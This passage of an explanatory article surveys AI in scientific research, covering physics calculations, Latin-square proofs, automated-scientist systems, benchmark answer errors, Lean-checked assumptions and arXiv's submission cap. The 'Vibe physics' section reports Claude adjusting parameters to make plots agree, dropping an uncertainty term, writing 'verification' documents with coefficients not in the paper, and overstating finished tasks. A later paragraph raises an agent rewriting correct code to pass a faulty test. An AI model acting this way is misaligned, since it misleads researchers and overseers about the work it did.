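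The public challenge had a downside for Dixon's group, which had been trying to reach nine loops since 2023. Von Hippel had assumed a company would talk to the researchers involved before starting, as AI companies had mostly done until then. Anthropic contacted Dixon only afterward, and von Hippel has since asked it to approach the scientists first if it takes on any of his other problems.

### A decade-old puzzle about jamming

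Jamming occurs when loose grains are packed tightly enough to lock into a rigid pile. About ten years ago, the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi found a mathematical relationship in the physics of jamming that they couldn't explain. Skuse (2026) reports in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* that they have now explained it with Claude's help and without a radical new theory. Dumé (2026) also covers the result in *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*.

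Parisi and Zamponi chose their problem years before any language model could have helped with it. They already knew the precise relationship they wanted Claude to reach, so they could reject any argument that led to a different one. An argument can also reach the right relationship through a faulty step, which someone who knows the theory is more likely to notice.

### Changing the question about Latin squares

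A project on Latin squares shows a human changing the problem partway through. Suppose a researcher wants to compare four fertilizers, A, B, C and D, on a field divided into four rows and four columns. In a Latin square, each fertilizer appears once in every row and once in every column:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Row 2 | B | C | D | A |
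| Row 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Row 4 | D | A | B | C |

This evens out differences between rows and between columns. But neighboring plots tend to have similar soil, so the comparison can still be biased if some pairs of fertilizers are usually closer together than others, as *How Unbalanced Must a Latin Rectangle Be?* (2026) explains. In this square, A and B are one column apart in three rows and three columns apart in the other, for a total of 6. A and C are two columns apart in every row, for a total of 8.

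A perfectly balanced square would give all six pairs the same total. The six totals always add up to 40 in a square of this size, so each would have to be 6⅔, which is impossible because the totals are whole numbers. Perfect balance is also impossible at sizes 7, 10, 13 and so on. A square's imbalance is the sum of the differences between the pairs' totals and the ideal total. Here, four pairs differ from it by 2/3 and two by 4/3, so the imbalance is 16/3.

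In *Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery*, Xia, Gomes and colleagues (2026) began with a different question. They wanted an algebraic recipe for perfectly balanced squares at the sizes where these can exist. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, could use SageMath, a fast program for listing cases, and a random search that gradually improves a solution. It listed all 672 solutions of a certain type at size 12 but found no pattern that carried over to other sizes. At size 18, the listing program found no solution within an hour.

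A human researcher then changed the question. Where perfect balance is impossible, how small can the imbalance be?

For size 13, the ideal total is 60⅔. Each of the 78 pairs must miss it by at least 1/3, so the agent first calculated that the imbalance had to be at least 26. But the best square from the random search had an imbalance of 69.3. The agent looked for a reason and noticed that every pair's total was even.

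The proof that this always happens is short. Across all the rows of a square of size n, a fertilizer appears once in each column, so its column numbers add up to n(n + 1)/2. For two fertilizers, the column numbers add up to n(n + 1), which is even. The difference between two whole numbers is even exactly when their sum is even, so the total distance between the two fertilizers is even too. Xia and colleagues make the same argument for pairs of rows instead of pairs of fertilizers.

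At size 13, a total can therefore be 60 or 62 but not 61. The totals must average 60⅔, and the imbalance is smallest when 52 pairs total 60 and 26 total 62. The first group misses the average by 2/3 per pair and the second by 4/3, which gives an imbalance of 69⅓. The random search had already found the best possible square. For size n in this series, the minimum imbalance is at least 4n(n − 1)/9. The agent went from the new question to a proof in about an hour, and the formula matched the smallest imbalance among all 576 Latin squares of size 4.

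The first draft of the proof was still wrong. It used a property of squares that repeat one rule from row to row, like the fertilizer square, but was presented as a proof for every Latin square. The agent sent the draft to four leading language models, and one of them found the mistake. The researchers also had the proof written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. This revealed a second error, in the construction of squares that reach the minimum. Lean then verified the corrected lower bound for every size in the series.

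Xia and colleagues concluded that the model reviewers were reliable at finding errors but not at making new claims. For example, the reviewers were confident that the imbalance of squares built with a certain formula would grow roughly as n^2.5, but in experiments it grew as n^3.6. The conclusion about finding errors also needs some caution, since three of the four reviewers missed the main error. If each reviewer had an independent 25% chance of catching such an error, all four would miss it about a third of the time.

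Lean's check also covers only part of the result. It proves that no square can have a smaller imbalance, but not that every size has a square with that minimum. The random search found such a square at every size in the series up to 52, and the question remains open for larger sizes.

According to Xia and colleagues, the project would have stayed stuck without the human's new question, because the agent never proposed it. This is a fair reading of their logs, but they didn't run the agent without a human to see whether it would eventually have changed course. The question was new to the project, but specialists had already raised this kind of question. *How Unbalanced Must a Latin Rectangle Be?* notes that Díaz, Le Bras and Gomes, who also worked on the Latin-square project, asked in 2017 how small the imbalance of a Latin rectangle can be.

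Newer models can produce more of the proof, as in *A counting proof for the smallest critical set in a Latin square* (2026). A critical set is a set of filled cells that leaves only one way to complete the square and includes no unnecessary cell, like the clues in a sudoku. A human chose the problem, supplied background papers and directed the work over three days in October, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote much of the proof.

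The claimed minimum is a quarter of the cells, rounded down. To test this, Claude counted the completions of every partly filled square with one clue fewer than that at sizes 3, 4 and 5, and ran random tests at sizes 6 and 7. A single square with exactly one completion would have disproved the claim. These tests cannot prove the claim for all sizes, so the result depends on the written argument.

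### Systems that choose their own hypotheses

Some researchers have also tried to let AI choose the hypothesis. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example. The researchers gave the system a small working program from one of three areas of machine learning. It proposed changes to the program, scored its ideas for interest and novelty, and searched the literature for earlier versions. It then ran the experiments and wrote a paper for about $15.

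Another language model reviewed the papers. In a test on real conference submissions, it predicted which ones had been accepted about as well as human reviewers did. But it read only the finished text and did not repeat the experiments, and Lu and colleagues advised readers to treat the papers as hints about promising ideas. Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025). Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and the system judged some well-known ideas to be new. Today's models write much better code, so those failures are weak evidence about current systems. Better coding doesn't fix the checking, though, because a model reviewer's approval doesn't show that a result is true or that anyone needed it.

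Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, had a stronger check because people tested its ideas in a laboratory. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, who described Robin in *Nature* in 2026, gave it the name of a disease as input: dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, compared possible ways to treat the disease and chose to help the cells behind the retina clear away debris, which they do less well in people with the disease.

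Robin then suggested drugs that might have this effect, and people tested them on cells in a dish. One worked. Robin analyzed the data, recommended a follow-up experiment on gene activity and proposed more drugs. In the next round, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, worked even better.

The laboratory tests showed that ripasudil helps cells in a dish take up debris. Showing that it prevents blindness would take clinical trials. Robin chose the mechanism, the drugs and the follow-up experiment, but people chose the disease, so it had less freedom than the phrase "choosing its own hypotheses" suggests. Similarly, Lu and colleagues chose the areas of machine learning and the starting programs for the AI Scientist.

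### Choosing an experiment and choosing a question

A model can be good at choosing the next experiment without being good at choosing the question. In the Latin-square project, the agent chose well when it examined the totals to find out why 69.3 was so far above 26. But the human had chosen the question that made the gap worth investigating.

The strongest evidence for models' judgment is about experiments. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended research tasks in AI. The models and 24 recruited experts designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill could not decide the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 was typically 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best expert attempt on each task, so it would have needed about 43 hours of computer time where the best expert needed 100.

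This comparison is demanding because a different expert could set the standard on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, models go from matching the best expert attempts to beating them by a factor of 2.3 in less than four months. But AI experiments usually give a clear score within hours or days. An ecologist may have to wait years for the next measurement of a forest, so a poor choice wastes far more time.

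Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got less favorable results when it tested models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

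That last weakness matters for any system that ranks its own ideas, as the AI Scientist did. A model that can't tell which result is most important may also struggle to judge whether a question is worth a year's work. This is only an inference, because Epoch's staff had already chosen the tasks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) had agents carry out complete studies of two questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two studies are a very small sample, since agents that produced acceptable work half the time would still fail both one time in four. The original researchers may also have favored their own approach, although they knew better than anyone what a good answer required.

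| Study | What people decided | What the models decided |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Eight research tasks | Which experiments to run and what to conclude |
| Epoch AI | Tasks from the group's own work | How to do each task and which findings to emphasize |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two research questions | How to carry out and interpret a whole study |

The results are compatible, because a model can reach an answer efficiently and still misjudge which part of it matters. None of the three studies measured the choice of question. Rahaman's test of idea combinations and the ratings of SciMuse's suggestions came closer, but neither followed a proposed question through to a finished result.

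### Whether people will keep the choice

Many physicists expect models to take over calculation well before they take over choosing the questions. Suvrat Raju, whose benchmark GPT-6 Astra nearly completed, told Kagan-Kans that "we've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do." Raju plans no second version of the benchmark because what remains is open research, for which nobody can write an answer key. Kagan-Kans suggests that models may let physicists calculate less, at least for a while, and return to an older, more conceptual way of working.

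According to 新智元, Dixon considers Claude's ability to carry out a complicated recipe a great success, but thinks the real turning point will come when a model proposes new physical principles before humans do. Commenting on the nine-loop result, the editors of *Science and Technology Daily* wrote that AI was a powerful partner but did not yet pose new problems.

Others doubt that this division will last. Von Hippel had noticed that scholars in one field after another dismissed AI until it reached their own. After it reached his, he wrote that models probably could not have done the nine-loop calculation six months earlier, and that anyone who expects progress to stop should give a reason. Xia and colleagues treat choosing a direction as an engineering problem. Their agent did not detect that its first question had become a dead end, and they suggest that a future system able to do so would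 depend less on human guidance.

Whether models can learn to choose good questions depends largely on whether anyone can score their choices. Developers can train a model on calculations because a program can mark the answers right or wrong. *TasteVal* suggests that they can also score the choice of experiments, by the computing needed to reach an answer. The choice of question is harder to score. Parisi and Zamponi's puzzle took a decade to solve, and its value to physics may take longer to become clear. Models could learn from which past questions proved fruitful, but the record mostly leaves out good questions that nobody pursued.

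The slow feedback is a problem for humans too. Specialists learn which questions are promising from a few decades of their own and their colleagues' experience, and are still often wrong. Von Hippel, who knew the nine-loop problem well, misjudged what it would take to solve it. A model with imperfect judgment would still be useful if specialists found its suggestions worth their time.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, object to treating solved problems as the measure of progress. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

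The Latin-square result shows the difference on a small scale. The random search found the correct minimum for size 13, 69.3, but did not explain it. The explanation, which the agent would have missed had it stopped there, is that the totals are always even. A student can follow the argument in a few minutes.

The nine-loop amplitude is harder to judge by this standard. One slice has more than 30 billion terms, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops, and reading them won't help anyone understand the theory better. Yet Dixon sees the result as a check on both his group's earlier work and Claude's, because Claude built on the group's methods and its two routes agreed. Long answers can also contain patterns that nobody was looking for. Dixon and his colleagues discovered antipodal duality, which Claude used for one of its routes, by comparing the results of earlier calculations.

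## What an exact calculation leaves unchecked

Claude's two routes to the nine-loop amplitude agreed on every coefficient, but Anthropic still asked Dixon to check the answer. The check was sensible because the same model had set up both calculations and could have misread the problem the same way both times. Exact arithmetic controls a program's rounding, but a published claim also depends on what happens before and after the program runs.

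### From a question to a published claim

The coin example from the beginning is simple enough to show every step, and a different mistake could enter at each one. Eight heads in ten tosses favor an unknown bias over fairness by a factor of exactly 1024/495, or about 2.07.

| Step | A possible mistake | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Someone writes down each toss twice | The person who tossed the coin |
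| Assumed model | The calculation treats every bias as equally likely, although real coins are nearly fair | Experience with real coins |
| Translation into a program | The program counts every order of heads and tails for one hypothesis and a single order for the other | Comparing the program with the question |
| Code | The program divides by n! instead of (n + 1)! | A test on one toss, where the evidence must be 1/2 |
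| Reference values | The textbook answer used in a test has a misprint | A second derivation |
| Search for earlier work | A researcher announces the formula as new, although it dates from the eighteenth century | A specialist in the subject |
| Interpretation | A reader takes 2.07 as proof of cheating | The usual scale for Bayes factors |

An exact calculation covers only part of the code step, because the program may still compute the wrong formula. Schwartz points out that even a computer-assisted proof is only as reliable as its code. Tests and planted instances help, but a badly chosen test can miss a bug. For example, a test with no tosses would miss the bug in the table's faulty program, which still gives the correct evidence of 1 because 0! and 1! are equal.

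No calculation can show that a result is new; that takes a search for earlier work. Schwartz's claim that fifteen of the thirty Feynman integrals are new depends on such a search, which found existing solutions for the other fifteen. If the search finds nine out of ten existing solutions, it probably missed one or two among the integrals counted as new. Models can help with the search, though finding an earlier result is much easier than establishing that none exists. *Free cumulants and the analytic trajectory bootstrap for Yang-Mills matrix integrals* (2026) thanks Claude for locating an earlier paper and recognizing that its method was related.

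### An exact answer from a bad record

Suppose someone tossed the coin five times, got four heads, and entered each toss twice. The program receives eight heads in ten tosses and correctly returns 1024/495. For the five actual tosses, the evidence is 4! × 1!/6! = 1/30 for an unknown bias and 1/32 for a fair coin, so the ratio is 32/30, or about 1.07. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a biased coin is 52%, while the duplicated data give 67%.

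The original list might reveal this error, since both tails would fall in the same pair. But this would be weak evidence, because it would happen by chance one time in nine even if the ten tosses were real.

The distortion from entering data twice grows with the amount of data. Sixteen heads in twenty tosses give a ratio of about 10 in favor of a biased coin, and entering each toss twice raises it to about 349. This time the error would be visible in the original list, because eight tails would form four such pairs by chance only about once in 16,000 lists. A person who received only the totals could not detect it. Researchers make the same mistake when they treat two measurements of one patient as measurements of two patients.

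A poor assumption can do as much harm as a bad record. If the analysis assumes that a biased coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, with every value in that range equally likely, then even for eight heads in ten real tosses, the program's exact calculation gives a ratio of just 1.17 in favor of bias.

### Assumptions that slip in along the way

Some assumptions enter a calculation without anyone deciding to make them. *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (2026) describes a calculation with Claude in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. It needed only twelve diagrams, so the physicists drew them by hand, labeled the particles and momenta, and gave Claude the images. They then checked the work in stages, for instance by reading Claude's code and verifying some factors manually.

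Each of these checks found problems, all caused by wrong assumptions Claude made in intermediate steps when its instructions were not strict enough. As a final test, the physicists compared the results with those of a collaborator who had done the same calculation without Claude. This protects against errors better than running Claude again, because a person working separately is less likely to make the same unstated assumptions.

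### When the reference answer is wrong

Comparing a result with a known answer works only if that answer is right. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that the answers in physics benchmarks are often wrong. The Yale-led team ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on questions from four benchmarks and collected the 250 model answers that the benchmarks' own graders had rejected. Physics PhD students then looked for the cause of each rejection.

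| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct answer marked wrong | Real mistake by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 were real mistakes in physics. Many of the others had simple explanations. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same number. Another question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave no distance or timing data. The model replied that the time couldn't be determined, but the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

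A question about starlight shows how an expert's answer can go wrong at the last step. One observer sees four stars with equal angles between every pair. Another, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° and star 3 at 135° from both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j. The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative.

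In relativity, all observers agree on the ratio of (1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) to (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃). For the first observer it is 1, since all the angles are equal. The requested quantity is therefore

(1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2,

or about 0.586, as the model had answered. The reference solution had the right algebra and then a slip in arithmetic, which is one of the few errors in this section that a computer algebra program would have prevented.

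Other questions had no single right answer. One, from the CritPt benchmark, asked for the energy of a quantum magnet to three decimal places without specifying which of two common spin conventions to use. A program could compute the energy to a hundred digits under either convention, but the two results would differ by a factor of four.

Ansari and colleagues then repaired or removed the faulty questions and graded the models again, this time on six benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 13.0% to 94.6% on PRISM-Physics, from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics, and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) gives the CritPt increase as about 32% to 94.4%, but the 94.4% counts a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. A model that got each question right half the time would average 50%, but would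 score about 94% if one success in four attempts were enough. The set of questions also changed, since only 54 of the original 70 remained.

The count of 12 real mistakes could be wrong. Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 answers and disagreed about 56 of them, so a third review decided those cases. In 22 of them, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. Counting all 22 against the model would raise the total to at most 34, and the main conclusion would still hold. But the reviewers also saw an AI-written assessment, which may have influenced them, and nobody audited the 252 answers that the graders had accepted.

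A wrong reference value in a toolkit can be worse than none. If a test wrongly expects −√2, a correct program will fail it, and an agent told to make every test pass may change the correct code to match. Ansari and colleagues warn of a similar effect in training, where a flawed benchmark can reward wrong reasoning and penalize right reasoning. The BootLoops rule of recording the source of each reference value makes such an error easier to trace, but someone must first suspect that the value is wrong.

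Exact arithmetic could not catch most of the mistakes that remained after the corrections. The correct answer to one question was the sum of three whole numbers called symmetry factors. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but in all four attempts it gave the exact sum of their reciprocals, 35/384, instead.

John Sous, one of the Yale physicists, told The News International that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He was less sure about the earlier, "very artistic" stage, when physicists meet something confusing and build a model to explain it. His team also gave agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

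### Proofs that start from approved assumptions

One way to catch a bad assumption is to make the language model write it down. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes a harness that does this with Lean, the proof checker from the Latin-square project. A researcher asks a question in ordinary language. The agent proposes a mathematical model, states the assumptions it has added, and writes a proof that its answer follows from them. Once Lean accepts the proof, the researcher reads the assumptions and the conclusion, and either approves them or returns them to the agent with comments.

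Medvedev and colleagues gave each of four small problems to two agents working separately, one running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, but the human had to check only 16 to 97 of those lines.

The researchers work at an institute of organic chemistry, and the problem closest to their field is about when to add salt to a liter of water being heated from 20 °C so that the salted water boils as soon as possible. Both agents concluded that adding it immediately is no slower than waiting.

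The argument compares two pots that have received the same energy, one with the salt already in it and one with the salt still waiting beside it. Dissolving the salt cools the water slightly, so the salted pot is cooler. A cooler pot loses less heat to the room, and therefore more of the heater's energy stays in the water. Lean can verify that this conclusion follows, but only from several assumptions about the world:

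- the heater supplies constant power
- the pot loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room
- no energy escapes while the salt mixes in
- certain formulas, fitted to published measurements, give the heat capacity of salt water

The second assumption is false near the boiling point, where evaporation makes heat loss rise faster. But the conclusion still holds, because hotter water loses more heat than cooler water.

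An error in the heat-capacity formulas could be much more serious. The GPT-6.1 Sol agent extended its formula beyond the range of measured temperatures. Suppose the extended formula is wrong, and adding salt to very hot water warms it instead of cooling it. The salted pot would then lose more heat near the end of heating, and waiting might be faster. Lean would still accept the proof, because the proof assumes the formula. The reviewer would see a few lines of plausible coefficients and would need to know the thermodynamics of salt water to spot the error.

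The reviewer also has to judge whether the conclusion matters. Ten grams of salt cool a liter of water at room temperature by less than 0.2 °C. On a 1,500-watt stove, with a pot that loses 2 watts for each degree above room temperature, adding the salt immediately would save less than a tenth of a second.

Two of the other problems show how much a proven answer can depend on its assumptions. In one, two agents calculated how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C, and Lean accepted both proofs. One agent got about 22 minutes and the other 30 to 32, because they had chosen different cups and only the second agent allowed for the heat stored in the mug.

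In the other problem, the agents estimated the number of fish in a lake from simulated surveys. The Claude agent proved that the average of its estimate lay between 5,870 and 5,880 fish. With a different assumption about how easily the surveys detect fish, the proven range was 2,830 to 2,840, and with a third it was 17,000 to 17,100. Each range is at most 100 fish wide, but the choice of assumption changes the answer by up to a factor of six.

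Medvedev and colleagues accept that the human remains responsible for the assumptions, and expect future researchers to need to be fluent in Lean or a similar language. Their trials show that agents can write everyday scientific arguments in such a language, but not how reliably a reviewer notices a false assumption, because the researchers did not plant any. Such a test would be easy to add and more informative than further successful proofs.

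### Building verification into discovery

Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, argue that verification should be part of the discovery process itself, mainly because AI systems can generate so many hypotheses. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, a system that proposes a thousand will mostly add to the backlog. Many of the proposals will also fit the existing data without being true.

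Weak checking has harmed science in the past. In the 1920s, for example, the astronomer Walter Adams announced that light from the companion of Sirius had the shift that general relativity predicted. The measured and predicted shifts agreed, but both were only about a quarter of the modern value. Both his measurements and the theoretical assumptions were flawed.

Some of the same researchers helped develop AI-Hilbert, a program that searches for formulas that fit the data and also follow from known laws. A cart that accelerates steadily from rest shows the idea. Its speed v, distance d, acceleration a and time t obey two laws, v = at and 2d = vt. Suppose a student measures v, d and a but has no clock. Noisy measurements might fit v² = 2.1ad slightly better than v² = 2ad. But only the second formula follows from the laws, because

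v² − 2ad = v(v − at) − a(2d − vt),

and both brackets on the right are zero. AI-Hilbert returns an identity of this kind with its formula, so a skeptic can multiply it out without trusting the program. The older AI-Descartes does the work in sequence. It first finds formulas that fit the data and then uses a theorem prover to measure how far each is from what the theory implies.

The known laws may be wrong. If air resistance slows the cart, its acceleration is not constant and v² = 2ad fails, although the identity is still valid. A system that accepted only what followed from current theory would have rejected some of the most important discoveries in physics. Cornelio and colleagues partly address this problem. AI-Descartes can compare rival theories with the data, and AI-Hilbert can work with laws that are incomplete or contradict one another, though it then proves only that a formula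 approximately follows from them.

The method also needs laws in mathematical form, which much of biology and medicine lacks. Cornelio and colleagues acknowledge that verification in those fields depends on experiments, clinical trials and statistics. They were also doubtful about using Lean broadly in the natural sciences, because scientists share no complete set of axioms and translation into formal language can introduce errors. Medvedev's harness doesn't need a complete set of axioms because a human approves the assumptions for each problem, but that person must also catch any translation errors.

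Cornelio and colleagues also worry that AI could make science too uniform and remove useful mistakes, and they mention Alexander Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin. This is a weak argument against checking, because Fleming's accident was a contaminated dish, not a false claim, and other scientists still had to test whether penicillin worked.

### Correct results that nobody understands

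A result can pass every check and still leave scientists unable to explain it. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks whether physics is entering a period of discovery without understanding. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, some programs learn what ordinary particle collisions look like and then flag unusual ones. One such search, reported in 2024, found no significant deviation from the standard theory. If a later search finds one, physicists may know that something is unusual without knowing what it is.

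Logan Wright, another of the Yale physicists, expects this to happen with experiments too. According to The News International, he thinks AI will soon design one that humans cannot comprehend. He has Claude control the laser pulses and collect the data in a study of a rubidium atom, and it can do in one night what would take a person a week.

The problem is milder for a toolkit such as BootLoops than for a neural network, because people can read the toolkit's programs. But they may still not know why the answer has the form it does, as with the nine-loop amplitude.

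The physicist David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow told Malone that he cares more about whether a result is reproducible than whether it is interpretable. That priority is reasonable, but reproducing a calculation does not test its inputs. Anyone who reruns the coin calculation with each toss entered twice will get the same wrong answer, 1024/495.

Admir Greljo of the University of Basel suggests that humans could repeat an AI's calculations and also test its predictions. Testing predictions is more powerful because it brings in new data. For example, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time should give about 80 heads in the next 100 tosses, and a fair coin about 50, so people can see which prediction was right without understanding the original calculation.

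People can only test predictions in the cases they think to check, and understanding helps them choose those cases. For example, a student who knows that v² = 2ad assumes constant acceleration will test it on a falling feather first, while a student who has only checked that it works for carts has no particular reason to doubt it for the feather.

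## The costs of publishing model-generated science without verification

Retracing a derivation or testing a prediction takes an expert's time, and language models now produce results much faster than experts can check them. Schwartz ran into this problem in December 2025, well before he built BootLoops.

### The errors in one physics paper

In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz describes a calculation about collisions between electrons and positrons. Each collision throws out a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes the spray's shape. Physicists have measured very precisely how often each value occurs. At one kink in the distribution, the Sudakov shoulder, the usual approximations fail and the theory gives nonsense. Schwartz wanted Claude to fix the prediction there. He chose the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and could therefore judge every step.

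Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 first drew up a plan with 102 tasks in seven stages. After three days Claude had finished 65 of them and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. There had been signs of trouble, such as Claude saying it had finished the first stage after doing 7 of its 14 tasks. But the draft looked professional until Schwartz read it closely.

When Schwartz pressed Claude about a term containing ln 3 that seemed out of place, Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem". He then found that it had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors.

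In a later plot, the prediction's uncertainty band was supposed to combine three kinds of uncertainty. Claude left one out because it had decided it was too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. If the three uncertainties were 4%, 2% and 1%, combining them as independent errors would give about 4.6%, but leaving out the first would give only 2.2%. A measurement 3% away from the prediction would then agree with it under the full band but appear to contradict it under the narrower one.

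The most serious mistake was in the paper's central formula, on which everything later in the paper depended. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, so even Schwartz missed the error at first, and he needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem. Once he told Claude which part to derive again from first principles, Claude corrected it.

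Claude was also unreliable at checking its own work. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with known results, it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. It stated without proof that an effect was proportional to a particle's momentum, but when Schwartz made it start again, the effect turned out to be proportional to the square of the momentum. Claude also tended to stop looking after it found one error, so Schwartz had to keep asking until it found no more.

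Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, and the models caught some of each other's errors. Agreement among Claude, GPT and Gemini was a good sign, but in a few cases all three had missed the same terms. He also had to tell Claude which cross-checks physicists normally use. Each cross-check revealed bugs. Claude could do one in about five minutes, while a student new to the method might take two weeks.

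Getting the results right by supervising Claude took about a week. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI. But the correct final plot looked similar to the doctored one, so someone who saw only the plots could not have known which to trust.

Newer models make fewer calculation mistakes than Claude Opus 4.5, which is now a year old, but a paper can mislead even when every number in it is right. Suppose a human-designed method raises a score by 20 points and a model's method raises it by 0.4. A program can recompute the smaller gain, but this check won't flag a paper that calls the gain a breakthrough, so a reader needs the data as well as the text.

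### What checking costs

Suppose models produce 1,000 results, of which 200 are wrong, and an expert needs five hours to check each one. Checking them all takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

Publishing a result without checking it leaves the checking to readers. If twenty readers each check the same result before using it, they spend 100 hours on work the author could have done in five. If they don't check, the errors spread. If a new paper relies on five of these results, chosen at random, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%.

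An automatic check can save experts most of the work of finding errors. If 200 of 1,000 results are wrong, and the check passes every correct result and 1% of the wrong ones, 802 results remain and only 2 of them are wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to about 0.25% without expert review.

This assumes that the check can detect every kind of error. Suppose half of the 200 wrong results start from bad data or a false assumption, which the program doesn't test. All 100 of those pass, along with 1 of the others, so 901 results remain and 101 are wrong, or about 11%. Experts still have to judge the data and assumptions, but they no longer need to repeat the calculations. If each result takes one hour to judge, they need 901 hours instead of 5,000.

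### Limits on preprints

Preprint servers get many of these papers first, because researchers post work there before peer review. arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions more than doubled in eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports these figures on arXiv's behalf and adds that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

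Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit two new papers per calendar month, whatever the field, and to have no more than three active submissions at a time. Boboris explains that how fast anyone could write papers used to have a practical limit, and volunteer moderators dealt with the few people who far exceeded it. AI has made that limit uncertain. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation and works out what to expect from authors who use advanced AI.

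In a Chinese report on the new rule, 闻 (2026) explains that a rejected paper still counts toward the limit because it has already taken a moderator's time. arXiv also complained of thin papers and of "salami" papers, which slice one study into several. Submissions to its AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years.

A cap on submissions reduces the number of papers but does not test whether they are right. arXiv's moderators judge whether a paper is suitable but do not peer-review it. If 20% of submissions contain a serious error, removing half of all submissions at random leaves the error rate at about 20%. The rate falls only if authors hold back their weakest papers or spend more time on the ones they submit. The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every co-author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns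 submitting.

Early figures don't show whether arXiv's author cap works. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, more than in September, but October is a day longer. The daily average barely rose, from about 1,345 to 1,355, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

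Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has made the pace of science depend on how much time its moderators have. Researchers who use AI may get from a question to a result in days, and the work is still human science if people choose the questions and judge the results. The cap could delay some of these researchers considerably, since one person would need eighteen months to submit the 36 manuscripts that the BootLoops project produced in three months. If those papers are sound, other researchers lose by waiting for them. However, lifting the cap would not give the moderators more time.

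High output is also not proof that a model wrote the papers. *36 Preprints Withdrawn* (Bik, 2026) describes 36 preprints posted under the name Edward Mason on SSRN, Elsevier's preprint server. Of these, 31 are dated within eleven days in August 2026. Many of Mason's manuscripts criticize people who investigate scientific papers, including Bik. Bik questioned the author's identity and asked about the use of generative AI, and by late November SSRN had marked all 36 as withdrawn. But SSRN's notices do not mention AI or identify specific problems, and Mason says the name is real, so the case is not evidence about model-generated science.

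### Limits at conferences

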